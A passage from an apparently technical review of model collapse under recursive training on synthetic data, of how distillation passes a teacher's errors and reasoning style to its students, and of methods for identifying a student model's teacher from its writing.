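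*ForTIFAI* (2025) proposes countering the shrinkage by training only on the less predictable samples. In the bell-curve example, this means using only samples from the tails. But if the method leaves out too many samples near the center, the variance can grow without limit.

### Collapse in language models

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought model collapse to wide attention in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They proved that collapse occurs for the unbiased estimate and gave a similar argument for discrete outcomes such as words. Rare material tends to disappear first. If a phrase appears in one of every 1,000 answers, a sample of 1,000 answers misses it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the next model simply reproduces the frequencies in that sample, the phrase is permanently lost.

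They also tested OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, and continued for nine generations. Fine-tuning on the original text lowered perplexity on the original test text from 115 to 34, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Training later models on generated text alone raised perplexity by 20 to 28 points.

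The generated text also degraded. Given a passage about the builders of medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Later models tended to produce sequences that were likely under the first model, but they also produced some that were very unlikely under it.

Part of the narrowing probably came from generating text with beam search, which looks for high-probability continuations and so removes rare wording even when the model has learned it. When Shumailov and colleagues penalised repetition, the later models did even worse.

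The study also found that performance fell only slightly when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation. This result received less attention than the collapse, but it became central to the later debate.

### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the severe results depended on discarding all earlier data in each generation. They compared this practice ("replacing") with "accumulating", where each model trains on the original data plus the text generated by every earlier model. They trained small models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and measured the loss on test stories in nats per token.

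| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulating | Generation 4, replacing | Generation 10, replacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| GPT-2, 9M, less random sampling | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126M parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not tested |

Accumulating data slightly lowered the loss, while replacing it raised the loss in every case. Replacement did far more damage when sampling was less random, at a temperature of 0.3 instead of 1.0, which supports the suspicion about beam search.

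Accumulation also gives later models more data. To check whether this explained the result, Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced all the data but made each synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated one. The small GPT-2 model's loss still rose, to 2.18 in the fourth generation. The original stories therefore helped in a way that extra synthetic stories did not. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment does not show that the data kept must be human.

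The researchers explained the difference with linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from several inputs. Let c be the first model's expected error. After n generations, the expected error is:

- with replacement, c × n
- with replacement by ever larger synthetic datasets, c × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)
- with accumulation, c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

After 100 generations, these come to 100c, about 5.2c and about 1.6c. When data accumulate, the batch added in generation i makes up 1/i of the dataset, so its random noise shifts the fitted model 1/i as much as it would if the model were trained on that batch alone, and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The sum of these terms is always less than π²/6, or about 1.64. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extends this result beyond linear regression.

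Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues found the corresponding limit for the bell curve in *Collapse or Thrive?* (2024). If data accumulate, the expected variance settles at σ₀² × sin(π/√n) / (π/√n), where σ₀² is the original variance and n is the number of samples per generation. This is 98% of the original variance with 100 samples per generation and 84% with ten.

A developer cannot train on an ever-growing dataset, so Kazdan and colleagues also tested models that each trained on a fixed-size random sample of the accumulated data. Error grew more in these models than in models trained on all the accumulated data, but it usually levelled off. When new data replaced the old, error kept growing.

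Preventing collapse does not make synthetic data as good as original data. When Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on different mixtures, a small amount of synthetic data helped if they had 1,024 original examples or fewer. With more than that, adding synthetic examples almost always hurt. Training on original data alone could even beat training on ten times as much original data with synthetic data added. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that image models trained on accumulated data still slowly got worse. The faces these models generated kept major features such as gender but lost glasses and accessories.

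### Where the dispute stands

Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions, including any increase in error, unlimited growth in error, loss of variance and loss of rare material. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited it as evidence that accumulation prevents collapse.

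The bell curve example has the same ambiguity. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this growth comes from the mean drifting, not from the loss of variance. It also depends on which variance estimate the example uses. With the unbiased estimate, the mean's expected squared drift after t generations is tσ₀²/n, which grows without limit. With maximum likelihood, the shrinking variance makes each new step smaller, and the expected squared drift never exceeds σ₀². The variance disappears in both versions, but only the version with the unbiased estimate meets the definition based on unlimited error.

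Schaeffer and colleagues also calculated how long total collapse would take. In a simple model of discrete outcomes, the expected number of generations is proportional to the number of samples times the entropy of the original distribution, which would mean trillions of generations for datasets the size of the public web. They expect future models to avoid runaway error but lose some rare material, and they say it is unclear how much or how quickly.

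Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, accept that training only on synthetic data leads to collapse and advise developers to keep some original data in every round. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) summarises the theory in similar terms. Researchers still disagree about how much synthetic data is safe. Xie and Hu describe a limit that depends on the task, while the accumulation results allow the share of original data to shrink towards zero.

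These positions are less opposed than they seem, because they rely on different standards. Xie and Hu take their limit from *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, in which Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) calculated how much synthetic data later models can use while staying close to the first one. Meeting that standard requires exponentially less synthetic data than real data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked only whether the error stays bounded, which is much easier to achieve.

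Accumulating data does not always prevent collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that maximum-likelihood training on accumulated data avoids collapse under standard assumptions, but it also constructs artificial cases without those assumptions in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes having models check their own synthetic data when original data is scarce.

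### One round and many rounds

Teacher hacking and model collapse both begin with a limited sample from an imperfect source. They differ in which error grows. Suppose a teacher's mean is off by b, and a student estimates that mean from n of the teacher's answers, which have variance σ². The student's expected squared error is

b² + σ²/n

More answers reduce the second term but leave b² unchanged. If each student then teaches the next, and the expected variance stays at σ², the error after t rounds is

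b² + tσ²/n

In a single round of training on a large dataset, most of the student's error comes from the teacher's own error, b. Over many rounds, sampling errors add up and can become larger than b. Fresh or additional teacher answers reduce the sampling error in both settings, but correcting b requires information from outside the teacher, such as human answers.

Most distillation has only one or a few rounds, so a developer has more reason to worry about inheriting a teacher's faults than about runaway collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) examines networks of models that learn from one another and finds that a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing, as long as all the data traces back to stable sources. A fixed teacher is stable in this sense, so its student inherits the teacher's error without increasing it.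 Specific traits may behave differently from average error, and a later section follows some of them over ten generations.

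## Borrowed reasoning style and lost accuracy

Some student models end up less accurate than both their teacher and their own starting point, although a perfect copy of a fixed teacher would make only the teacher's errors. In May 2026, researchers reported that fine-tuning a model on another model's answers to everyday questions often made it worse at mathematics, even when the teacher was the stronger model.

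### Everyday answers, worse mathematics

The students included three Qwen3 models, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.1. The teachers ranged from the small Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers trained each student on a teacher's answers to prompts from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary requests. They used LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. They then tested each student on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks: IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions; MMLU; MATH-500, a set of competition problems; and a set of harder Olympiad problems.

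Scores on IFEval and MMLU mostly held steady. On the two mathematics tests, some students lost a lot of accuracy and others lost little, depending on the pairing. The training seemed to damage extended reasoning, since an MMLU answer takes a single token while a mathematics problem usually takes a long chain of steps, and accuracy within MATH-500 fell more on the harder problems. Removing the few simple mathematics problems in Alpaca made no difference.

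### Three explanations that fit badly

Qwen students lost accuracy even after training on answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are stronger models, so weak teachers don't fully explain the loss. A line fitted across the teacher-student pairs also predicted a substantial loss when teacher and student performed equally well. Weak teachers may still have made the loss worse. Most of the correlation between the performance gap and the loss came from the Llama models, which are poor at mathematics. Without them, the correlation fell to 0.389.

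The damage correlated only weakly with the perplexity of the teacher's text under the student, which measures how poorly the student predicts that text. This suggests that the main cause was not the large and erratic changes needed to fit unfamiliar text. For example, lists of three-digit numbers written by a teacher had higher perplexity than its chat answers but did much less damage.

The number lists are a weaker test than they seem, because random text has high perplexity even when teacher and student agree. If a teacher picks each three-digit number uniformly at random, training cannot reduce the student's expected loss below ln 900, or about 6.8 nats, per number. A student can therefore have high perplexity on the lists and still have little to learn from them. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that forgetting depends on how far fine-tuning moves a model, measured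 by the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models on the new task. The perplexity results do not rule out this relationship.

The researchers also tested whether training had added noise to the weights, which would lower accuracy on every kind of prompt. They labelled half the training examples "mode A" and half "mode B", with the student's own answers in one mode and the teacher's in the other. At test time, the student lost accuracy only when the prompt carried the teacher's label, which noisy weights would not explain. When the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, two Qwen students showed the same pattern, but Llama-3.3-70B lost accuracy in both modes. The researchers suggested that it may have had trouble telling its own text from that of its teacher, Llama-3.1-8B.

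### An unfamiliar way of reasoning

The researchers favoured a fourth explanation, that students had adopted a reasoning style they could not use well. They used "reasoning style" to mean a model's habitual phrases, order of steps, checks and notation. Qwen models, for example, normally lay out mathematics in LaTeX and markdown, but stopped doing so after training on Llama-3.1-8B's chat answers. Reinforcement learning had made these models good at reasoning in their own style but not in Llama's.

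The best evidence that the students kept their mathematical skill came from an experiment that restored their accuracy. The researchers took students that had learned from Llama-3.1-8B and briefly fine-tuned each one on chat answers it had written before that training. Most quickly regained their original accuracy, and a small set of generic chat answers could hardly have retaught them Olympiad mathematics.

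Prefilling, or starting the student's answer with text from its original version, also helped. A prefilled opening could raise accuracy just by solving part of the problem, so the researchers gave the same Qwen openings to Llama models. The Llama models improved much more slowly than the damaged Qwen students.

In another test, the researchers used two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a separate reasoning stage. They trained the models on a teacher's answers with reasoning switched off, then tested them with it switched on. The models lost less accuracy, presumably because training had changed how they wrote answers but not how they reasoned. The number lists also fit this explanation, since they contain no reasoning to imitate.

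An odd tone did little harm by itself. Students trained on their own answers written in a pirate's voice kept nearly all their accuracy, except on IFEval, which penalises some features of pirate speech.

The researchers considered most of this evidence weak on its own, and some results were uneven. In one experiment, they included examples of the teacher's answers in the prompt during training and removed them at test time, so that the student could learn to use the teacher's style only when the prompt showed it. This protected Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 fairly well, but Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-4B much less. Reinforcement learning often but not always restored accuracy.

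The researchers also let a damaged Qwen3-30B try each Olympiad problem up to 64 times and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The gap between its score and the original model's narrowed but did not close. The damaged model could evidently still find many of the solutions, but less often. However, some narrowing would happen anyway as both scores approached their ceiling, and the remaining gap may mean that part of the loss went beyond style.

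### The same content from different writers

Two models' answers to the same prompt differ in content as well as style. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, came closer to separating style from content. They had GPT-4.1 write answers that showed a particular trait, such as concern for animals. Either GPT-4.1 or the student, Qwen3.5-4B, then rewrote those answers to make the reasons for the trait more explicit. Training on the student's rewrites preserved more accuracy on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, but GPT-4.1's rewrites taught the trait more strongly.

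Rewrites by the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 also lowered GPQA scores. Rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger relative of the student, preserved scores about as well as the student's own rewrites did. Similarity to the student therefore seemed to matter more than the rewriting model's ability.

De la Fuente and Conmy also tested the remedy on Qwen3-32B, which had lost accuracy on GPQA after learning from Claude Opus to answer from a philosophical outlook centred on impermanence. Mixing Qwen3-32B's own answers to generic prompts into the training data from the start prevented most of the loss and kept the new behaviour. Claude Sonnet's answers to the same prompts did not help. Adding Qwen3-32B's answers only after the main training restored accuracy but weakened the new behaviour.

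Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, combined text from a teacher and a student within a single response. The student, Qwen3-8B, wrote the connecting text ("Okay, let's see"), while the teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote the parts that solved the problem. Each model produced up to 20 tokens at a time. A small classifier found where the text changed from one type to the other, discarded the tokens after that point and switched to the other model. The student wrote the whole final answer. They compared this mixture with simpler ways of dividing the work on 80,000 programming questions.

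| Training text | LiveCodeBench-V5 (coding) | OJBench (coding) | AIME 2024 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 18.8% | 76.7% |
| All by the teacher | 41.3% | 8.7% | 76.9% |
| Teacher's reasoning, student's answer | 47.9% | 12.5% | 77.8% |
| Student's reasoning, teacher's answer | 35.3% | 14.0% | 74.8% |
| All by the student, given the teacher's answer | 51.5% | 14.2% | 72.0% |
| Teacher's solution steps, student's connecting text | 62.9% | 25.4% | 80.4% |

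Replacing the teacher's connecting text and final answers turned a loss of 14 points on LiveCodeBench-V5 into a gain of 8. Reasoning style alone does not easily explain two other results. Students trained on their own reasoning followed by the teacher's answer did worst on LiveCodeBench-V5, perhaps because a correct answer after faulty reasoning teaches a model to ignore its own reasoning. Students trained entirely on their own text also lost accuracy, although seeing the teacher's answer may have changed how they wrote.

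A borrowed style evidently does not harm every kind of reasoning equally. Huang and colleagues trained on programming, and with the teacher's text, programming suffered while mathematics held up. In the May 2026 experiments, training on everyday chat harmed mathematics.

Other work also suggests that the match between teacher and student matters. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Gemma-3-12B forgot more than Qwen3-14B after both learned from Qwen3-32B, though the two students also differed in their earlier training. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) reports that shifting expert answers towards the student's own distribution improved generalisation and reduced forgetting. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* reports that a stronger model's polished solutions were often rated higher in quality than small models' own solutions but were worse training data for the small models.

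### Training on corrupted reasoning

Experiments on the form of reasoning produced much more encouraging results. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 long reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 and raised its score on AIME 2024 from 16.7% to 56.7%. To find out which features of a trace mattered, they took 4,618 correct traces from another teacher, QwQ-32B-Preview, and corrupted them in different ways. To test whether wrong answers mattered, they instead used a similar number of failed attempts.

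| Training traces | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 89.2% | 40.0% | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 88.6% | 30.0% | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits randomised | 85.6% | 30.0% | 62.0% |
| All digits randomised | 5.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| Words like "wait" removed | 86.6% | 33.3% | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 81.8% | 23.3% | 56.1% |
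| All steps deleted, final solution kept | 79.2% | 13.3% | 49.5% |
| All steps swapped for steps from other problems | 77.0% | 10.0% | 44.5% |

Students lost little accuracy when their training traces contained many false statements, as long as the steps followed one another sensibly. This agrees with Yu and colleagues' finding that traces with wrong answers train students nearly as well as correct ones. Shuffling the steps removed the whole benefit, even though every step was still there. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points and small differences in the table mean little.

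The students trained on shuffled steps had learned the words used in careful reasoning but not how to use them. More than 92% of their answers opened with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. Students trained on swapped steps sometimes wrote a "Case 2" without a "Case 1".

Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, asked whether a model without special reasoning training could supply the reasoning style for student models to learn. They prompted GPT-4o to imitate the reasoning of models like R1, with stages for exploring and checking and phrases like "What if" and "Let me double-check". They kept only traces that reached the correct answer, then compared students trained on about 18,000 of these traces with students trained on the same number of R1 traces.

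Training on R1's traces raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.4% to 68.4%, and training on GPT-4o's imitations raised it to 64.2%. When the researchers altered the imitations to end in wrong answers, the model still reached 48.2%, compared with 40.6% after training on questions and answers without reasoning. Correctness therefore mattered more here than in the experiments by Li and colleagues, but GPT-4o's imitations still produced most of the gain from R1's traces.

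Lippmann and Yang called this "stylistic replication", but their definition of style included how often a trace backtracks. Checking a result or trying another method is part of solving a problem as well as a way of writing about it. They also noted that the traces with wrong answers contained correct reasoning up to the end, and they did not claim that style alone improves reasoning. Li and colleagues' work supports this caution, because removing keywords like "wait" lowered accuracy only a little, while breaking the sequence of steps lowered it a lot.

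*The Emperor's New Reasoning*, by Yang, Huang and colleagues, found that small models improved after training on as few as ten examples in the right format, even when the examples contained garbled text or wrong answers. So little data probably taught the models to use skills they already had. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that model-written traces with wrong answers could train students better than human-written ones, partly, it suggests, because the model-written traces were more similar to the student's own output. Human-written traces became better training data after a language model paraphrased them.

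### When borrowed form helps

The effect may depend on what the student's new form of reasoning replaces, which would explain both these successes and these failures. Before training on long traces, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct almost never used words that signal a check or a change of approach, and it answered MATH-500 problems in 684 tokens on average, compared with 3,972 afterward. It had checked its work so little that a borrowed habit of checking was an improvement. Qwen3-8B, the student model in Huang and colleagues' study, had already been trained extensively in its own form of long reasoning, so it had more to lose.

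The borrowed reasoning style also has to suit the task. Li and colleagues trained the same Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on short worked solutions instead of long traces. Its average answer on MATH-500 shrank to 515 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 70.4%. Training on chat answers to everyday requests may also lower accuracy by teaching a student to solve problems in fewer or less careful steps, much as Kimi-K3's student on CL-bench learned to reason too briefly.

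Training a model only on its own text avoids these losses but limits what it can learn. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) describes a method in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen worked examples. The method preserved existing skills well but had difficulty turning a model that answered directly into one that reasoned step by step. A model that lacks a useful form of reasoning may need to learn it from another model.

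A student can copy the form of its teacher's reasoning without being able to use it. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) reports that some small students copied long reasoning mechanically, repeated themselves and never gave a final answer. Hu and colleagues observed a similar failure, in which students copied the length of their teachers' reasoning but not how it varied with difficulty.

In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) altered the internal activations of a teacher model, Gemma-3-12B, to make its style harder to learn from. The altered model wrote in one of four styles: informal thinking aloud, dense jargon, a digression into an irrelevant problem, or a false start followed by a correction. The teacher's accuracy changed little, but students trained on a mixture of the four styles mostly scored about 6–12% lower on mathematics problems than the same models trained on the teacher's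 normal answers. These reductions are relative, so a score of 70% would fall to between about 62% and 66%. The effect on multiple-choice tests was much smaller.

The digressions did the most harm on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where they cut one student's accuracy by up to 32%. Yet the teacher was most accurate on GSM8K when it wrote in this style. Paraphrasing the traces with an older model that replaces words and reorders sentences did not help the students. It did help to have Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct remove the digressions and write plainly, which suggests that the harm came more from how the reasoning was organised than from its wording.

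### A coding agent's habits

Students can also copy a teacher's way of working. A coding agent is a model that solves a programming task through a series of actions, such as searching files, editing code and running tests. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared the coding agent SWE-agent-LM-32B with its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The student is a Qwen2.5-32B model fine-tuned on recorded runs of the teacher. The comparison covered 284 runs by the teacher and 498 by the student on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems.

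The student used every type of action the teacher used. The most distinctive habit of both models was running a test immediately after creating a file. This sequence was over-represented by a factor of 9.7 in the teacher's runs and 6.0 in the student's.

The student's actions were less varied than the teacher's. Their entropy was 0.41 bits lower, which is equivalent to choosing among about a quarter fewer equally likely actions (2^(−0.41) ≈ 0.75). The student had learned all of the teacher's actions but relied more heavily on some of them.

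Oderinwale compared the two distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two agents use each action at the same rate and 1 when they have no actions in common. The divergence was 0.25 between teacher and student, compared with 0.52 between different generations of the same model family and 0.53 between runs of one model in two software frameworks. Oderinwale studied only one teacher–student pair and did not measure Qwen2.5-32B before fine-tuning, so the results cannot show how much of the similarity came from training.

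Copying the teacher's habits had little connection with success. The student's successful runs shared 20.4% of the teacher's patterns of tool use, and its failed runs shared 19.3%.

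## Recognising a teacher's writing in its student

The resemblance between Oderinwale's two coding agents may have had causes other than training. Separating the effect of training from those causes requires students whose training data is known and a way to recognise a model's writing. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) had both in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, and found that a single answer is usually enough to identify the model that wrote it. They also found that a student fine-tuned on a model's output picks up much of that model's recognisable style.

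### Telling chat models apart

Sun and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, so an answer's topic did not indicate which model wrote it. They fine-tuned a classifier on 10,000 answers from each model and tested it on another 1,000 from each. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

In experiments with smaller open models, classifiers trained on responses to one collection of prompts identified which model had written responses to other collections with 88% to 99% accuracy. Models from the same family were harder to tell apart, and accuracy among four sizes of Qwen2.5 was 59.8%, where guessing would give 25%.

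To locate the signature, the researchers altered the answers in various ways and trained a new classifier on each version. They did the same for four base models, which continued passages of web text instead of answering questions.

| Text given to the classifier | Five chat models | Four base models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 87.3% |
| Punctuation and layout removed | 95.1% | 75.4% |
| Words also shuffled | 88.9% | 68.3% |
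| Letters shuffled instead | 39.1% | 38.9% |
| Layout alone, all words replaced by "xxx" | 73.1% | 38.5% |
| Paraphrased by GPT-4o mini | 91.4% | 71.7% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 74.0% |
| Summarised in a paragraph | 58.1% | 44.7% |
| Guessing | 20% | 25% |

Much of the signature is in the choice of words, since shuffling them lowered accuracy by only about six points more than removing punctuation and layout did. Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" less often than the other chat models, while GPT-4o favoured "certainly" and "overall". The first token of an answer was enough to identify the model with about 50% accuracy.

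Layout alone identified the chat models fairly well but helped little with the base models. Assistant training probably produces most of a model's layout habits, although a model continuing a web page also has less reason to write headings and lists. Because the clues overlap, the percentages can't be treated as separate shares of the signature.

Sun and colleagues concluded from the paraphrases that the signature also lies in content, such as how much detail a model gives. Accuracy fell much further on summaries, which remove most of that detail. But paraphrases can keep the order of the points and many of the original words, so testing on them does not cleanly separate content from style.

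### Newer models

The researchers collected these answers between November 2024 and February 2025, so all five models are now old. Others have since studied similar questions under different conditions.

In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) reused Sun and colleagues' code to identify which model had rewritten the abstract of a scientific paper. With one type of classifier, accuracy ranged from 76.9% to 95.3% for an older set of models and from 63.0% to 90.4% for a newer set, depending on which models it had to tell apart. The newer set included GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5. The lower figures do not show that signatures are fading, because rewriting leaves a model less freedom than answering a question and the classifiers had far fewer examples to learn from.

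*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) used prompts that left models almost free to choose what to write about. A simple classifier identified the model family 80.4% of the time but the individual model only 49.6%.

The most recent test used current language models instead of a trained classifier. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) showed the models a single story, news article or op-ed and asked which model had written it. The texts came from 34 models from 11 developers. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right developer for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for at most 35% of the texts by models from the other eight developers. They usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT, "perhaps due to distillation".

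A simpler possible explanation is that models unable to recognise Kimi's style named the closest style they could recognise. The guessing models were given no samples of each developer's writing, so they had to rely on their training, which probably included far more text by Claude and GPT than by Kimi. Desai and colleagues found that success at naming human authors depended heavily on familiarity.

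### What students inherit

Sun and colleagues also trained student models, which gives much firmer evidence about whether students inherit a teacher's style. In one experiment, they fine-tuned two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, on the same dialogues written by ChatGPT. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two models' outputs apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

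In the other experiment, two teachers, the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, answered the same prompts. A separate copy of the base model Qwen2.5-7B was then trained on each teacher's answers. A classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time, almost as well as it could tell the teachers apart (99.9%).

These accuracies set lower limits on the total variation distance, TV, between the students:

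- for two base models taught by ChatGPT, TV ≥ 2 × 0.598 − 1 ≈ 0.20
- for one base model taught by two teachers, TV ≥ 2 × 0.989 − 1 ≈ 0.98

If these tests also used 1,000 answers per model, sampling error makes the first bound uncertain by about 0.04 and the second by about 0.01.

The second bound is close to the maximum of 1, so the two copies of Qwen hardly ever produced answers that the other was equally likely to give. They started from the same weights and saw the same prompts, so the difference must have come from the teachers' answers, apart from chance variation between training runs. The bound does not show that each copy resembled its own teacher, because two students can become different without either picking up its teacher's style. Testing the students with a classifier trained on the teachers would have shown whether they did.

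The first bound is weaker evidence because the true distance could be well above 0.20 if the classifier missed some differences. The choice of classifier matters, since BERT, an older one, reached 91.1% on the five chat models while the best one reached 97.1%. But the bound was 0.93 before fine-tuning, so the shared dialogues removed most of the differences that this kind of classifier can find.

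### Tracing a student to its teacher

Some AI companies forbid customers to use their models' answers to train competing models, so these companies have an interest in identifying a student model's teacher. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Who Taught You That?* with GPT-2 students and five possible teachers from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The students learned to summarise, answer questions or follow instructions.

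Two obvious methods failed to identify a student's teacher. The first picked the teacher that gave the student's text the lowest perplexity, but Gemma gave high perplexity to summaries by its own student. The second measured how similar the student's text was to each teacher's, and its average AUC was about 0.52. AUC is the chance that a score ranks a true match above a false one, so guessing would give 0.5.

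Grammatical patterns worked better. Wadhwa and colleagues replaced each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and found the 50 most common sequences of four parts of speech. They trained a classifier to recognise the teachers from these sequences, then applied it to the students' writing. It picked the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 20% for guessing. Word sequences scored 44% to 68% and did slightly better than grammar on general instructions. Grammar may help because different models use much of the same vocabulary to answer the same question, while a habit such as opening with "Let me try" recurs across questions.

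*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) developed this idea into a method called SCOUT. It counts sequences of three to five parts of speech in each answer and averages the counts over many prompts to make a profile of each candidate teacher. It discards the 15% of sequences whose frequency varies least between candidates. It then measures the distance between the student's answers and each profile.

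Raw distances can mislead because some candidates write in a generic style that is close to everyone's. SCOUT corrects for this by comparing the candidates with one another. Write D(M, T) for the average distance from model M's answers to candidate T's profile. The score is

Z(S, T) = [D(S, T) − average of D(T′, T) over the other candidates T′] / σ(T)

where σ(T) is the spread of the other candidates' distances from T. The lowest score wins, and if the runner-up is too close, the method names nobody. Suppose a student is 0.40 from candidate A and 0.45 from candidate B. The other candidates average 0.42 from A and 0.60 from B, with a spread of 0.10 in both cases. The scores are −0.2 for A and −1.5 for B, so SCOUT picks B even though A is nearer.

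Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on small students with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, each trained on about 1,000 answers from one of three teachers. They kept only students that had improved on their base models, 19 trained on mathematics and 19 on conversation. Given four candidates, SCOUT identified the teacher of 18 of the mathematics students and 15 of the conversation students. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the list, SCOUT never attributed a student to another candidate.

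The signature also survived some kinds of further training. Other groups had developed 12 public models from two of DeepSeek's R1 students, mostly through reinforcement learning. Choosing from ten candidates, SCOUT traced all 12 models to R1 on each of four sets of prompts.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, took a different approach, comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. For each candidate teacher's answers, they calculated the average per token of

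log S(y | x) − log R(y | x)

where R is the earlier version. The candidate whose answers became most predictable is the likely teacher. This identified the teacher of all 19 students in their controlled tests. Without the earlier version, the student's raw probabilities pointed to the right teacher for only two of the 19, partly because some teachers' text is easy for any model to predict.

### Where attribution fails

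SCOUT is less accurate when the candidates include other models trained on the same teacher's answers. Jang and colleagues took seven models trained on R1's answers, all of which SCOUT had traced to R1. When they added the other six to each model's list of candidates, SCOUT picked R1 for only one of the seven. Rawat and colleagues' method, which could use the earlier checkpoints, still picked R1 for six.

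Training on a second teacher can also hide the first. When the researchers fine-tuned students on 800 answers from a new teacher, SCOUT identified the new teacher in all 36 cases after a quarter of the training. In a similar experiment with 18 cases, they removed the new teacher from the list of candidates at the end of training. SCOUT then identified the original teacher in six cases, the number expected from guessing among the three remaining candidates. Failure to detect a teacher is therefore poor evidence that a developer never used it.

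The results on conversation also depend on how many common patterns SCOUT discards. On one set of prompts, it traced all 12 R1 descendants when it discarded 10% or 15% of patterns, but only one when it discarded none or 25%. On mathematics, the percentage discarded made no difference to the results for these models.

Rawat and colleagues' method is limited by its need for the student's probabilities and a suitable earlier version of the student. When they hid R1's reasoning and used only its final answers, accuracy on public R1 students fell to zero. This is a serious problem because many companies hide their models' full reasoning. Deciding whether any candidate was the teacher was also harder than picking the best match. A decision threshold fitted to some teachers was right in only 46 of 76 cases involving other teachers.

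### Why resemblance is not proof

Two models can write alike because both learned from the same web text. People have posted many ChatGPT conversations online, so a developer can train on ChatGPT's writing without sending it a prompt. The two models may also be students of the same third model. Wadhwa and colleagues list such overlap among the limitations of their method, and Jang and colleagues warn that a low SCOUT score does not by itself establish distillation.

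A resemblance between two models' writing also doesn't show which one learned from the other. Sun and colleagues removed one model at a time from their classifier's training data and checked which of the remaining models the classifier attributed its answers to. They added Phi-4, a Microsoft model trained on a large amount of synthetic text. The classifier attributed 55.9% of GPT-4o's answers to Phi-4, but GPT-4o could not have learned from Phi-4, because the version they used dates from August 2024 and Phi-4 came out that December. The classifier also attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to GPT-4o, which may reflect distillation, shared data or only that no other model in the set was a closer match.

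Even a fairly reliable sign of distillation can mislead when shared sources are common. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models trained directly on one teacher's answers, and 90% of those closely resemble it. If 30% of the other 900 also resemble it because of shared web text, there are 90 true matches and 270 false ones, so only a quarter of the models that resemble the teacher trained on its answers.

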